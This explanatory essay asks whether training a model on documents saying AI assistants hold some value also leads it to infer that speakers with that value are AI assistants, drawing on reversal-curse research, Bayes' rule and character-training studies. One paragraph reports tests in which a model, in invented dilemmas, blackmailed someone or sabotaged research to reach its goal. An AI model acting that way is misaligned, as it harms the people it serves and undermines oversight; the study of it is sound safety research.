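# Does teaching a model that "AI assistants are X" also teach it that X signals an AI assistant?

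## How a language model comes to act as an AI assistant

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model, a neural network that predicts text, which its developer has trained further to answer people in one consistent character. One of the newer ways to shape that character is to generate thousands of documents stating that AI assistants hold some value, such as honesty or concern for animals, and train the model on them. Developers hope the model will then show that value when it answers as an assistant, which requires a link from being an AI assistant to having the value. It is much less clear whether the same training also builds the reverse link, so that a model that encounters the value in an unnamed speaker starts to expect that the speaker is an AI assistant. The answer depends on which words the model has to predict, from which other words, and at what stage of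 training.

### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In an example from *Large Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), an imagined model is given "So long and thanks for" and assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.08 to "that". To produce text, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

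Training uses text that already exists, so the right answer is always at hand. At each position the training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and takes minus its logarithm. If the text went on with "all", the loss at that position is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it went on with "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, about 2.53. Over a text of T tokens the losses add up to the quantity that RLHF Book's *Definitions* gives as the standard training objective (averaged there over the whole training set):

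$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Here x_t is the token at position t, and θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers (usually billions) that determine its predictions. Training changes the weights in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss.

A model can learn a great deal this way. To finish "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is", another of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, it needs to have learned who wrote the book. But this sentence only trains the model to produce the name from the title, because in every document the model learns to predict later text from earlier text. It has to predict the title from "The author of", before Virginia Woolf's name appears. To learn to produce the title from Woolf's name, the model needs other sentences. The web has plenty of these for a famous author but may have none for an obscure one.

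### What each stage trains on

Developers train a model in stages, which differ mostly in their training text. The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo models are a convenient example because the institute publishes the data and code for every stage.

Pretraining comes first and accounts for nearly all the text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens from sources such as web pages and academic PDFs. Every token counts towards the loss. The Olmo team then midtrained the model on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve code, mathematics and question answering, and trained it further on long documents. The result is a base model, which only continues text. The team deliberately included some instructions and worked reasoning in the midtraining mix, so even this base model had been trained on assistant-like text before anyone trained it to be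 an assistant. Base models are also trained on a lot of writing about AI, including science fiction and, increasingly, people's accounts of their own conversations with chatbots.

Document training uses the same loss on text that a developer has generated for a purpose. In the usual form, described by Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, the developer trains a base model, generally before any chat training, on documents that look like pretraining text but contain facts, rules or motivations meant to influence the model's later behaviour. The documents have no user or assistant turns. In their own experiments, Baines and colleagues generated a corpus of many document types from a short description of the target rule or motive, then mixed it half and half with ordinary pretraining text.

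A developer can teach a model the assistant's values through documents that describe them or chats in which the assistant states them. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They converted documents about Claude's intended character into questions and answers, trained separate models on each version, and found that the models trained on the documents did better on tests of factual recall. Their explanation is that pretraining has already accustomed the model to learning facts from documents. A chat answer could teach the fact too, but it could also teach the model that the assistant tends to make things up on that topic.

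Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually opens with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on conversations with good replies, and goes on to methods that use preferences or rewards to favour some replies over others. A chat template wraps each message in markers that give its role: system (standing instructions), user or assistant. The loss changes as well. RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* explains that developers mask the prompt, which means that the user's words drop out of the loss and only the assistant's replies count. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) writes this out with a mask m that equals 1 for the assistant's tokens and 0 for all others. Slightly simplified:

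$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\sum_t m_t} \sum_{t} m_t \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

The model still receives the masked tokens as context, so it learns to answer the user, but it isn't trained to predict what the user will write. Masking can remove most of the text from the loss. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) compared documents with question-and-answer pairs. The documents supplied 5.12 million tokens to learn from, and the pairs supplied about 0.19 million after masking.

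In a chat transcript, the marker that opens the assistant's turn comes before the reply, so the loss trains the model to predict how the assistant speaks, given that the assistant is speaking. It doesn't train the model to infer from a way of speaking that the speaker is an assistant, because the chat software supplies the marker. In documents, every token counts toward the loss and whoever generates the text chooses the word order, so they can train either prediction. "The AI assistant objected to the cages" trains the model to predict the objection from the assistant, while "The one who objected to the cages was an AI assistant" trains it to predict the assistant from the objection.

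Because post-training comes last, it can also undo much of what a model learned from documents. Baines and colleagues trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers of trading ships who follow a charter of rules rather than pursue profit. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. When the two later called for different choices, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of those examples with ones that favoured profit cut the figure to 13%. Yet the two versions described and endorsed the charter about equally often in ordinary chat, so a model can retain what it learned from documents, and repeat it when asked, without acting on it.

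### Many voices and one default

The text in a pretraining corpus comes from a huge number of people, and the writer's identity is a strong clue to what comes next. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) defines a persona as the hidden characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. The same person may write stiffly at work and loosely to friends, but how they respond to a given situation stays constant. A model that can infer these characteristics from the opening of a text will predict the rest better, so training favours models that do.

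*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example of a story continued by a base version of Claude. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and in the model's continuation David writes her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story sensibly, the model needs some representation of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. It likewise needs some representation of the speakers to continue a speech by Barack Obama or a quarrel on a web forum. A base model can write in so many voices because it has had to predict all of them.

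A base model can imitate a helpful assistant, among other voices. Marks and colleagues describe an early method in which researchers put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request, and the base model continued in the same style. Without such examples, the results are erratic. Given only "What is the capital of France?", a base model may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany? What is the capital of Italy?" because lists of questions are a common kind of text, whereas after instruction tuning the model answers "Paris".

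Post-training makes the set-up unnecessary. The training examples repeatedly follow the assistant marker with replies from the same sort of character, until the model produces that character unless something in the conversation leads it to another. This default character is the assistant persona. Anthropic compares the process to choosing one character from an enormous cast and placing it centre stage, and Marks and colleagues have developed the idea into the persona selection model. The model can still produce other characters on request, such as a pirate or a convincing poisoner for a novel.

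Minder and colleagues call the step in which post-training attaches a persona from pretraining to the assistant persona binding. This step can fail. They put first-person moral reflections into about a tenth of their pretraining documents to build one well-defined persona, and found that much of the benefit disappeared when the later chat data did not match that persona.

So the assistant is a character, and the model is the network that writes it. The network also reads and writes about other characters, some of them AIs. From here on, "AI identity" means the network's representation of a speaker as an AI assistant, whether that speaker is the assistant it writes or a character in a story.

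### Putting values into the character

Character training is the part of post-training that deliberately shapes the assistant's traits, values and manner. Lambert, in *An Introduction to Character Training*, ranks it above two easier ways of changing how a model behaves. Developers can write instructions into the prompt, which works surprisingly well but isn't stable, or they can alter the model's internal activity while it runs. Anthropic added character training with Claude 3 in 2024, aiming at traits like curiosity and open-mindedness. The large companies have not disclosed their full methods.

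In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) built a public version of character training. They wrote a constitution for each of eleven personas, consisting of about ten first-person statements ("I am..."). A teacher model answered a set of questions with the constitution in its prompt, and a student model answered the same questions without it. Training then pushed the student towards the teacher's answers and away from its own. Next, the student generated 12,000 transcripts in which it reflected on its character or talked with a copy of itself, and it was trained on those too. The average correlation between three different models' rankings of some 150 traits rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after. The trained models were also better than prompted ones at staying in character when users tried to make them drop it.

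Companies care about an assistant's character partly because customers do. They also care for safety reasons, since nobody can write a training example for every situation an assistant will meet, and developers want something that carries over to the ones they missed. Axios (2026), in *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"*, describes the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 as a bet that teaching a system to reason about values will last better than guardrails alone. Kutasov and colleagues found some support for this bet when they tested Claude Sonnet 4 in invented dilemmas where an AI could blackmail someone or sabotage research to reach its goal. Training on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant declining very similar temptations only reduced the rate of bad behaviour from 22% to 15%. Training on replies that also reasoned about the ethics of the case reduced it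 to about 3%.

However, values attached to a character may apply only so far as the model is playing that character. In one of the sabotage tests, Kutasov and colleagues found that the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

### In the weights or in the prompt

Information can affect a model's answer through its weights or its prompt. Training changes the weights, which then stay the same from one conversation to the next. The prompt is the text the model is currently processing. Jurafsky and Martin point out that prompting changes only the context and the network's activations, not the weights. A prompt that tells a model to talk like a pirate therefore has no effect on later conversations that don't include it.

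A model can reverse a fact much more easily when the fact is in its prompt than when it learned the fact through fine-tuning. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) used sentences about fictional celebrities that give the name first and the description second. They then gave the model a description and checked which of several names it preferred. With all the sentences in the prompt, the model chose correctly almost every time. After fine-tuning on the same sentences, but without them in the prompt, it almost never did. A model that can infer an identity from a trait when both are in the prompt may therefore be unable to do so from what it learned in training.

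Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiment uses documents that say AI systems trained to be helpful, harmless and honest come to feel empathy for non-human beings. They state in a footnote that the reverse association, from such empathy to AI, will not form. Suppose a model has trained on thousands of these documents and is then given, without them, a short story about an unnamed agent that manages repairs for a warehouse. The agent finds a nest in a wall and puts off the work until the chicks have flown. The story never mentions AI or says what the agent is. If asked what the agent is, does the model give "an AI" a higher probability than it would have before the training?

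## "Assistants are X" and the statements mistaken for its reverse

If the model takes the warehouse agent for an AI, it has inferred something its training documents don't state. People easily confuse "AI assistants care about animals" with its reverse, and both with two other statements, one about speakers who lack the value and one about speakers who aren't assistants.

### Four links

Suppose, to begin with, that every AI assistant cares about animals, without exception.

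| Link | Statement | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | If the speaker is an AI assistant, it cares about animals | Assumed |
| Contrapositive | If the speaker doesn't care about animals, it isn't an AI assistant | Yes |
| Reverse (or converse) | If the speaker cares about animals, it is an AI assistant | No |
| Inverse | If the speaker isn't an AI assistant, it doesn't care about animals | No |

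A single vet who loves animals refutes both the reverse link and the inverse link, because she has the value without being an assistant. Any example that refutes one also refutes the other, since the inverse link is the contrapositive of the reverse link. The vet does not contradict the forward link, which concerns only assistants.

So a model that had learned that AI assistants are X, and reasoned correctly, would not conclude that the warehouse agent must be an AI. This matters when interpreting the research, because the best-known experiments on whether models can reverse what they learn used a different kind of sentence.

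### Identities and generalisations

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gave its name to the failure of a model trained on "A is B" to produce A when given B. One of its examples is "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space". Only one woman can be the first, so "was" works like an equals sign and the sentence is equally true in reverse. The paper's main experiment used made-up facts with the same pattern, in which each description was meant to fit a single person, such as the director of "A Journey Through Time".

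"AI assistants are kind" uses the same verb, but to place one category inside a larger one, kind people and things, which also includes many nurses and grandparents. The reverse, "kind people and things are AI assistants", is false, so a model that fails to infer it isn't showing the reversal curse.

Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) describe a fair test of reversal in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*. (Masked diffusion models learn to fill in blanked-out words using the text on both sides.) The test starts from a fact in which A stands in some relation to B, and asks the model to get from B back to A by the inverse relation. For example, the inverse of "is the parent of" is "is the child of". They warn that if the original fact doesn't support the reversed question, swapping A and B "may instead probe inappropriate over-reversal".

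A model can therefore make mistakes by reversing too few statements or too many. Jeon and colleagues add that their theory explains how a model can reuse stored evidence when the order changes, but doesn't show that the model can tell whether a reversal is valid. A model might correctly reverse the statement about Tereshkova and, for the same reason, be too quick to assume that kind speakers are assistants.

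Everyday sentences that look like identities can't always be reversed the way an equation can. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) gives the example "A mental illness is the same as a physical illness", which makes a different point when the two illnesses are swapped. Language models learn from sentences like these, so it isn't obvious that they should come to expect symmetry.

Linguists classify "AI assistants are kind" as a generic, a generalisation with no "all", "most" or "some" in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* explains that no single one of these words can be added to every generic without changing its meaning. "Ducks lay eggs" is true although only mature females do, and "books are paperbacks" sounds false although most books are. Exceptions also weaken the contrapositive, since a bird that never lays eggs may still be a male duck.

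Stegenga (2024), in *The Natural Probability Theory of Stereotypes*, argues that a generic can make any of several claims about probability, and that listeners work out from context which one the speaker means. Write A for "the speaker is an AI assistant", X for "the speaker shows the value", and P(X | A) for the probability of X given A. His readings of "assistants are X" would be:

- all assistants show X: P(X | A) = 1
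- most of them do: P(X | A) > 0.5
- assistants show X more often than some comparison group: P(X | A) / P(X | not A) > 1
- some of them do: P(X | A) > 0
- only assistants show X: P(A | X) = 1

If "AI assistants are X" is read as "only AI assistants are X", it states the reverse link directly. Stegenga's example of this reading is "dogs have canine transmissible cancer", which is true because no other animal has it. Hardly anyone would read "AI assistants care about animals" that way, but "AI assistants accept being retrained" comes close, since few other speakers are in a position to accept or refuse. Some values therefore signal an AI assistant because of what they are about, whatever the word order of the training documents.

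Tessler and Goodman (2016), in *The Language of Generalization*, treat a generic as true when the share of the category with the property is above a threshold that the listener doesn't know. Suppose the listener starts out thinking that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely for both the share and the threshold. A large share is above more of the possible thresholds than a small one, so hearing the generic shifts belief towards large shares, and the listener's average estimate of P(X | A) rises from 50% to about 67%. A listener who knows how common the property is in other categories will start from that knowledge instead.

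Language models also seem to read generics as strong claims that allow exceptions. *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?* (2024) tested whether "all", "most" or "some" fitted best when added to naturally occurring generics. Across three Mistral models, "all" and "most" each fitted best about 40% of the time, and "some" about 18%. It therefore makes sense to treat the forward link as a high probability rather than a rule.

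### The links as probabilities

The probability that a speaker is an assistant and also shows X can be written in two ways, as P(A | X) × P(X) or as P(X | A) × P(A). Setting them equal and dividing by P(X) gives Bayes' rule. Here the bottom line is P(X), split into the assistants who show X and the other speakers who do:

$$P(A \mid X) = \frac{P(X \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)}$$

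Suppose 50 of 1,000 speakers, or 5%, are assistants. At first, 20% of assistants and 20% of other speakers show X, so X doesn't help tell them apart. Training then raises the figure for assistants to 90% and leaves the others at 20%. Now 45 assistants and 190 others show X, so an ideal reasoner who sees X gives a probability of 45/235, about 19%, that the speaker is an assistant. If the speaker doesn't show X, the probability is 5/765, about 0.7%.

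| Assistants among speakers | X among assistants | X among others | P(assistant), given X | P(assistant), given no X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| 5% | 90% | 20% | 19% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 90% | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 99% | 90% | 20% | 99.8% | 92.5% |

Brazilek and Tidmarsh are right that the forward link doesn't guarantee the reverse link, but strengthening the forward link should raise P(A | X) if nothing changes for other speakers. In this example it rises nearly fourfold, although the speaker is still probably not an assistant. If P(A | X) didn't change in a model trained on their documents, either the model would not be reasoning ideally or the documents would have made X more probable for all speakers.

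The quantity that settles the matter is the diagnostic value of X, P(X | A) / P(X | not A). Bayes' rule is simpler in terms of odds, the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it isn't:

$$\text{odds of } A \text{ after seeing } X = \text{odds of } A \text{ before} \times \frac{P(X \mid A)}{P(X \mid \text{not } A)}$$

After training, the diagnostic value is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. In the third row of the table it is 1, so seeing X does not change the probability that it came from an assistant, even though nearly every assistant shows X.

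A trait can be diagnostic of a group without being common in it. In *Stereotypes*, Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016) use the same ratio to explain why people picture Floridians as elderly. Only about 17% of Florida's residents are elderly, but the state differs from the rest of the country more in old age than in any other trait. That difference is still small, so learning that an American is elderly is only weak evidence that they live in Florida. Bordalo and colleagues also stress that the ratio depends on the comparison group. For example, patience with repeated questions may distinguish an AI assistant from the average forum user but not from a primary-school teacher.

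Training could also raise or lower P(X | not A), the other half of the ratio, which affects the inverse link but is missed by measuring only the forward link. Human listeners often infer a contrast from a generic statement. In *The Unintended Consequences of the Things We Say*, children as young as four and a half used a generic about one group to infer something about an unmentioned group, as when "Boys play sports" suggests that girls don't. They didn't do this with matched statements about specific individuals. If a model drew the same sort of contrast, and P(X | not A) fell from 20% to 10%, P(A | X) in the example would rise to 32%. If training instead made the model expect more kindness from everybody, and P(X | not A) rose to 50%, P(A | X) would be only about 9%.

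The last row of the table matters most in a chat, where the assistant marker already identifies the speaker. Because the prior is 99%, the reverse link can add almost nothing, and seeing X raises the probability that the speaker is an assistant only to 99.8%. Not seeing X lowers it to 92.5%, which makes the chance that the speaker is someone else more than seven times as high.

In this example the contrapositive link matters more than the reverse link, partly because of the starting probability and partly because lacking X is stronger evidence than showing it. Showing X multiplies the odds by 4.5, while lacking it divides them by 8 (0.8/0.1). Training assistants to show X more consistently strengthens the contrapositive link much more than the reverse. If 99% of assistants show X, showing it multiplies the odds by just under 5, while lacking it divides them by 80.

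If each lapse were independent evidence, two would take the probability from 99% to 61% with the original figures, and three would take it to 16%. Lapses within one conversation usually aren't independent, so the real fall should be smaller. But if a model reasoned at all like this, a callous reply would lower the probability more than a kind one could raise it.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a Turing test in Finland in which judges tried to distinguish people from a language model playing a role. The judges relied on a cue that they thought no language model could reproduce convincingly. The model reproduced it, and they took the model for a human. Their step from "an AI couldn't do this" to "this isn't an AI" was a valid contrapositive inference, but it led to the wrong conclusion because they were wrong about what an AI could do.

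### Four meanings of a reverse link

The formula reduces identifying a speaker to a single number. But in a language model, a reverse link could show up in at least four kinds of behaviour, and a test of one may not reveal the others.

**Producing the word "assistant".** Given "The one who spared the chicks was an AI", the model might become more likely to continue with "assistant". This is recall, and tests of the reversal curse mostly measure something like it. Recall needn't involve a judgement about anyone, because a model can also produce "assistant" as the answer to the crossword clue "Helper (9 letters)".

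**Judging that an unnamed agent is an AI** is recognition, because the model can choose between answers it is given. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) tests this with 557 pairs of conversations from an earlier Turing test, in which a person questioned a human and an AI for five minutes. A language model reads both conversations and picks out the human. *HAL* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 was right on 64.81% of such pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

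Values are only one clue to whether a speaker is an AI, and perhaps a minor one. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), 82.5% of people's responses about what had given AI-generated conversations away mentioned style, most often tone. People may also underuse good clues. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), tone and conversationality predicted which speakers were AIs, but participants made only weak use of them. So even if training made a value a strong sign of an AI assistant, a model might not rely on it when asked to identify a speaker.

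Recognising an AI also doesn't make the model write like an AI assistant. When a model writes a detective story, the detective can work out that a chatbot wrote the ransom notes and will still talk like a detective.

**Shifting into the assistant persona.** Here the value changes how the model itself writes. Suppose a base model is continuing a forum post by a nurse who has just described rescuing a hedgehog. The model might take on the assistant persona, with its even tone and tidy lists of advice, without mentioning AI and while still having the nurse refer to her twenty years on the ward.

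**Describing oneself as an AI.** The model might instead have the speaker say that it is an AI. That doesn't require the assistant persona either, since a murderous ship's computer in a science-fiction story can say the same thing.

These distinctions help with an apparent conflict in Brazilek and Tidmarsh's paper. They justify their one-way claim by saying that AIs "represent knowledge uni-directionally". In another footnote, on emergent misalignment (broad bad behaviour after training on one narrow kind), they describe a persona as a cluster of behaviours with "tight bi-directional links", in which prompting one behaviour tends to activate the rest. Both could be true, because a model might be unable to get from concern for animals to the word "assistant", but if that concern has become part of the assistant's cluster, writing a character who shows it could still bring out the assistant's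 other habits.

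## The reversal curse: what was found and why it happens

Most evidence that language models store knowledge in one direction comes from recall tests, starting with those of Berglund and colleagues. They taught models invented facts, tested them on real ones, and then trained them on instructions.

### Invented people, real parents and reversed instructions

For the first experiment they had GPT-4 make up people with one-line descriptions, such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of "Abyssal Melodies". They split the facts into three groups of 30. Sentences in one group always put the name before the description, and sentences in another always put the description first. The last group gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents, so that models had a chance to learn that facts of this kind are reversible. Every fact came in 30 paraphrases per order. The researchers fine-tuned base versions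 of GPT-3 on all of this and tested them on the one-way facts, using questions and sentence openings that weren't in the training text. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, scored as follows:

| Order in training | Tested in the same order | Tested in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is low partly because matching a whole description exactly is harder than matching a name. The model had no general trouble producing names, since it did so almost perfectly for facts it had learned with the description first.

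A model could score zero accuracy and still have learned a weak reverse link. If training had raised the probability of the right name from one in a million to one in a thousand, the model would still almost never produce it. This matters for AI identity, where the question is whether the probability of "an AI assistant" changes at all. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared the probability of the right name with that of a random wrong one, in twelve training runs across four model sizes. No run showed a statistically significant difference, and in eleven of the twelve the wrong name was slightly more likely. Each run covered only 30 facts, so a single run could have missed a modest effect. In one run, the wrong name was typically about 2.7 times as likely as the right one, and even that gap wasn't significant. But if there were a real reverse link, the right name should have been more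 likely in most of the runs.

The second experiment tested GPT-4 on real celebrities and their parents. The model could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which gave the researchers 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave it the parent and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name her son.

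This is weaker evidence, because the researchers didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data. They suspect few web pages start from the parent and go on to the famous child. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals. That can't be the whole explanation, since base versions of Meta's Llama-1, which had no such training, were also much better at naming parents than children.

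The third experiment is the closest to value training, because the model had to act on what it had learned. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-1 models on instructions for answering 1,100 questions. One set put the question first (answer "What was your favorite book as a child?" with "Charlotte's Web"), and the other put the answer first (answer with "Charlotte's Web" when you see that question). For 1,000 of the questions, the training data also included the question followed by its answer. On the remaining 100, the models gave the right answer more than 80% of the time if the instruction had put the question first, and less than 7% if the answer came first. Even those correct answers were probably luck, since a model can sometimes guess which of the answers it has seen would suit a question.

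The researchers were trying to find a set-up in which reversal would work without training on the reversed facts themselves. None of these helped:

- models of other sizes and from another family, with a range of training settings
- other facts that appeared in both orders
- many paraphrases of each fact
- questions and answers in place of statements
- a larger dataset of 40,000 documents
- prompt tuning, which trains a set of numbers placed in front of the input and leaves the model's own weights alone

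Reversal worked when the fact was in the prompt. GPT-3 models of every size scored 100% in both directions, except the smallest, which scored 97% in one. As in Lampinen and colleagues' tests, reversal was difficult when the fact had to come from the weights.

In the online comments on *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"*, one reader doubted that the models were doing anything wrong, because many sentences with "is" can't be reversed. For example, a white horse is a horse, but a horse isn't necessarily white. Berglund, Tong and colleagues replied that some association should form even so. After reading "A mothered B", a model should expect sentences like "B knows A", but their results showed no sign of that kind of transfer. By the same reasoning, training on "AI assistants are kind" could make kindness evidence for an assistant, but the comparison of probabilities suggests that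 word order can prevent even that association.

### Evidence from other methods

Fine-tuning on a few thousand sentences is an artificial way to learn a fact, so the failure might have come from the method. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided the problem by training models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave the person's name first, then their date and place of birth, university, subject, employer and place of work. The researchers then used half of the people to train the models to name a person from these details, and tested them on the other half.

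Accuracy was close to zero, even when the question supplied all six details and asked only for a first name, and even when the training text contained five versions of each biography with the sentences shuffled. Using 50 times as much data and a model more than five times as large didn't help either. Only rewriting the biographies to put some of the details before the name raised accuracy. These models had seen tens of thousands of people identified from their details, so having only 30 facts in both orders probably didn't cause the failure in Berglund and colleagues' experiment.

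Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4 on *Pride and Prejudice*. Given a sentence from the novel, the model produced the next one 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, came across the same asymmetry using influence functions, which estimate how much an extra training text would change the probability a trained model gives an output. They noticed that the texts with the most influence on "The first President of the United States was George Washington" consistently mentioned the office before the name. To test this, they invented a Republic of Astrobia, whose first president was Zorald Pfaff, and measured how much various sentences would help a model complete "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was".

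Rewordings had a strong influence as long as the name came after the office. "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", which puts the name first, had much less influence. Its influence didn't change when the researchers deleted the part about the presidency, so the sentence had only made the model more likely to write "Zorald Pfaff", without teaching it who was president.

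The same thing happened with translation. Texts that gave English first and Mandarin second had the most influence on translating English into Mandarin. Grosse and colleagues report that swapping the two languages cut the influence at least tenfold, but in the example they print in full it fell from 0.116 to 0.030, or about fourfold. Mandarin text on its own scored 0.020, so most of the remaining influence probably came from the Mandarin itself rather than its pairing with English.

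Influence functions only approximate how a model would respond to small changes near its final weights. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that a model might learn during training to generalise across word orders in a way this method can't detect. But the method applies to ordinary pretraining, in models of up to 52 billion parameters, which fine-tuning experiments don't cover.

The case of Zorald Pfaff also shows why a test of the reverse link needs a control. Training on thousands of documents about AI assistants will make a model more likely to produce the words "AI assistant" in many contexts, so it may identify the warehouse agent as an AI for reasons unrelated to the chicks. Berglund and colleagues raised the same doubt when someone reported that reversal worked for an invented fact about Tom Cruise. With only one name in the training data, the model might have been producing "Tom Cruise"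 more often whatever the question. A test of the warehouse story therefore needs a second version in which the agent clears the nest away. Only a difference between the model's answers to the two versions would be evidence of a reverse link.

### Why training in one direction leaves the other alone

As with Virginia Woolf and her book, training on the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" teaches a model to predict the title from the name. This raises P(title | name), but no term in the loss measures P(name | title), so training does not directly optimize it. Jeon and colleagues call this kind of training signal "intrinsically directional".

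This may seem to contradict Bayes' rule, by which raising P(X | A) also raises P(A | X) if nothing else changes. But Bayes' rule applies to two ways of describing the same event, such as a speaker who is an assistant and shows X. A language model gives probabilities to pieces of text, and the two word orders are different pieces of text:

$$P(\text{name, title}) = P(\text{name}) \times P(\text{title} \mid \text{name so far})$$

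$$P(\text{title, name}) = P(\text{title}) \times P(\text{name} \mid \text{title so far})$$

A model can raise the first of these without changing the second, and this creates no inconsistency in its predictions about text. Only a reader who knows that both texts state the same fact would see one.

A toy model with a vocabulary of four words makes the asymmetry visible. The model looks only at the last word and keeps a table of weights, with a row for each word it may have just read and a column for each word that may come next. To turn a row into probabilities, it raises e to the power of each weight and divides by the total for the row. All the weights start at 0, so every word has a probability of 25%. When word y follows word x in the training text, each weight in row x changes by

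$$\Delta w_{x,v} = \eta\,\big(\mathbf{1}[v = y] - P(v \mid x)\big)$$

where v is the word at the top of the column, η is the size of the step, and the bold 1 stands for 1 if v is the word that came next and 0 otherwise. After three steps of size 1 on the text "Daphne director", the table looks like this:

| Word just read | Daphne | Uriah | director | composer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daphne | −0.54 | −0.54 | **1.63** | −0.54 |
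| Uriah | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| director | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| composer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weight from "Daphne" to "director" has risen to 1.63, so the model now gives "director" a probability of about 75% after "Daphne". Training did not change the row that contains the weight from "director" to "Daphne", so the probability of "Daphne" after "director" is still 25%. If another word had followed "director" in the text, training would have changed that row too, but by raising the weight for that word and slightly lowering the weight for "Daphne".

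Real networks don't have a separate row for each word. They represent words as lists of numbers and pass them all through the same weights, so learning one direction might spill over into the other. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, worked out how much spillover to expect in two simplified models. In the simpler one, the score for word y after word x is xᵀΘy, where x and y are fixed random vectors and Θ is the matrix that training adjusts. Swapping the words gives yᵀΘx, which is generally a different number, because training doesn't make Θ symmetric. The model learns many pairs in both orders and one pair in a single order. If L is the ordinary training loss and L_rev is the loss on the missing reversed pair, then at every time t, with high probability,

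$$\frac{L_{\text{rev}}(t)}{L_{\text{rev}}(0)} \geq \left(\frac{L(t)}{L(0)}\right)^{\varepsilon}$$

Here ε can be arbitrarily close to 0 if the vectors are long enough. With ε = 0.01, training that cuts the ordinary loss to a thousandth of its starting value still leaves the reverse loss at 93% or more of its starting value. Fine-tuning a model that has already learned to reverse other pairs gives a similar result.

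The second model is a one-layer version of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Under some simplifying assumptions, the probability it gives to the right word approaches 1 in the trained direction but never rises above 1/M in the untrained direction, which is the chance of guessing right at random from a vocabulary of M words.

The proofs cover only very short sequences in which each name is a single token, so they don't show what happens in a model like GPT-4. To test whether depth alone makes a difference, Zhu, Huang and colleagues trained a 24-layer network on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in one order. The network did no better than guessing on the 60 pairs in the order it hadn't seen. The scores linking the words were large for every direction in the training data and near zero for the missing one, much as in the toy table.

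They also considered a loss that trains both directions at once, but a model trained with it on "John is tall" would also learn to write "tall is John".

Grosse and colleagues suggest that the two directions depend on different layers of a large network. The lower layers start processing the words the network has read, and the upper layers determine exactly which word it produces. If a training sentence begins with "George Washington", the lower layers process his name. To answer a question about the first president, the upper layers have to produce his name. Layers don't normally share weights, so a change to how the network reads the name needn't affect how it produces it.

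If this account is right, a left-to-right model should be able to reverse a fact once the loss includes a term for predicting the name from the description. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested this by training a model to read a sentence with some words blanked out and then write the whole sentence. When the name is blanked out, the model has to produce it after reading the description.

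On Berglund and colleagues' fictional celebrities, this training reached 45% accuracy in reverse, compared with almost 0% for ordinary training. When the researchers repeated the training without ever blanking out the name, accuracy fell to 0%, as it did on two other sets of facts. It also fell to 0% in models that can read the words on both sides of a blank, one of which had scored 86% on the celebrities. So the training has to make the model predict the name, and access to the words on both sides isn't enough.

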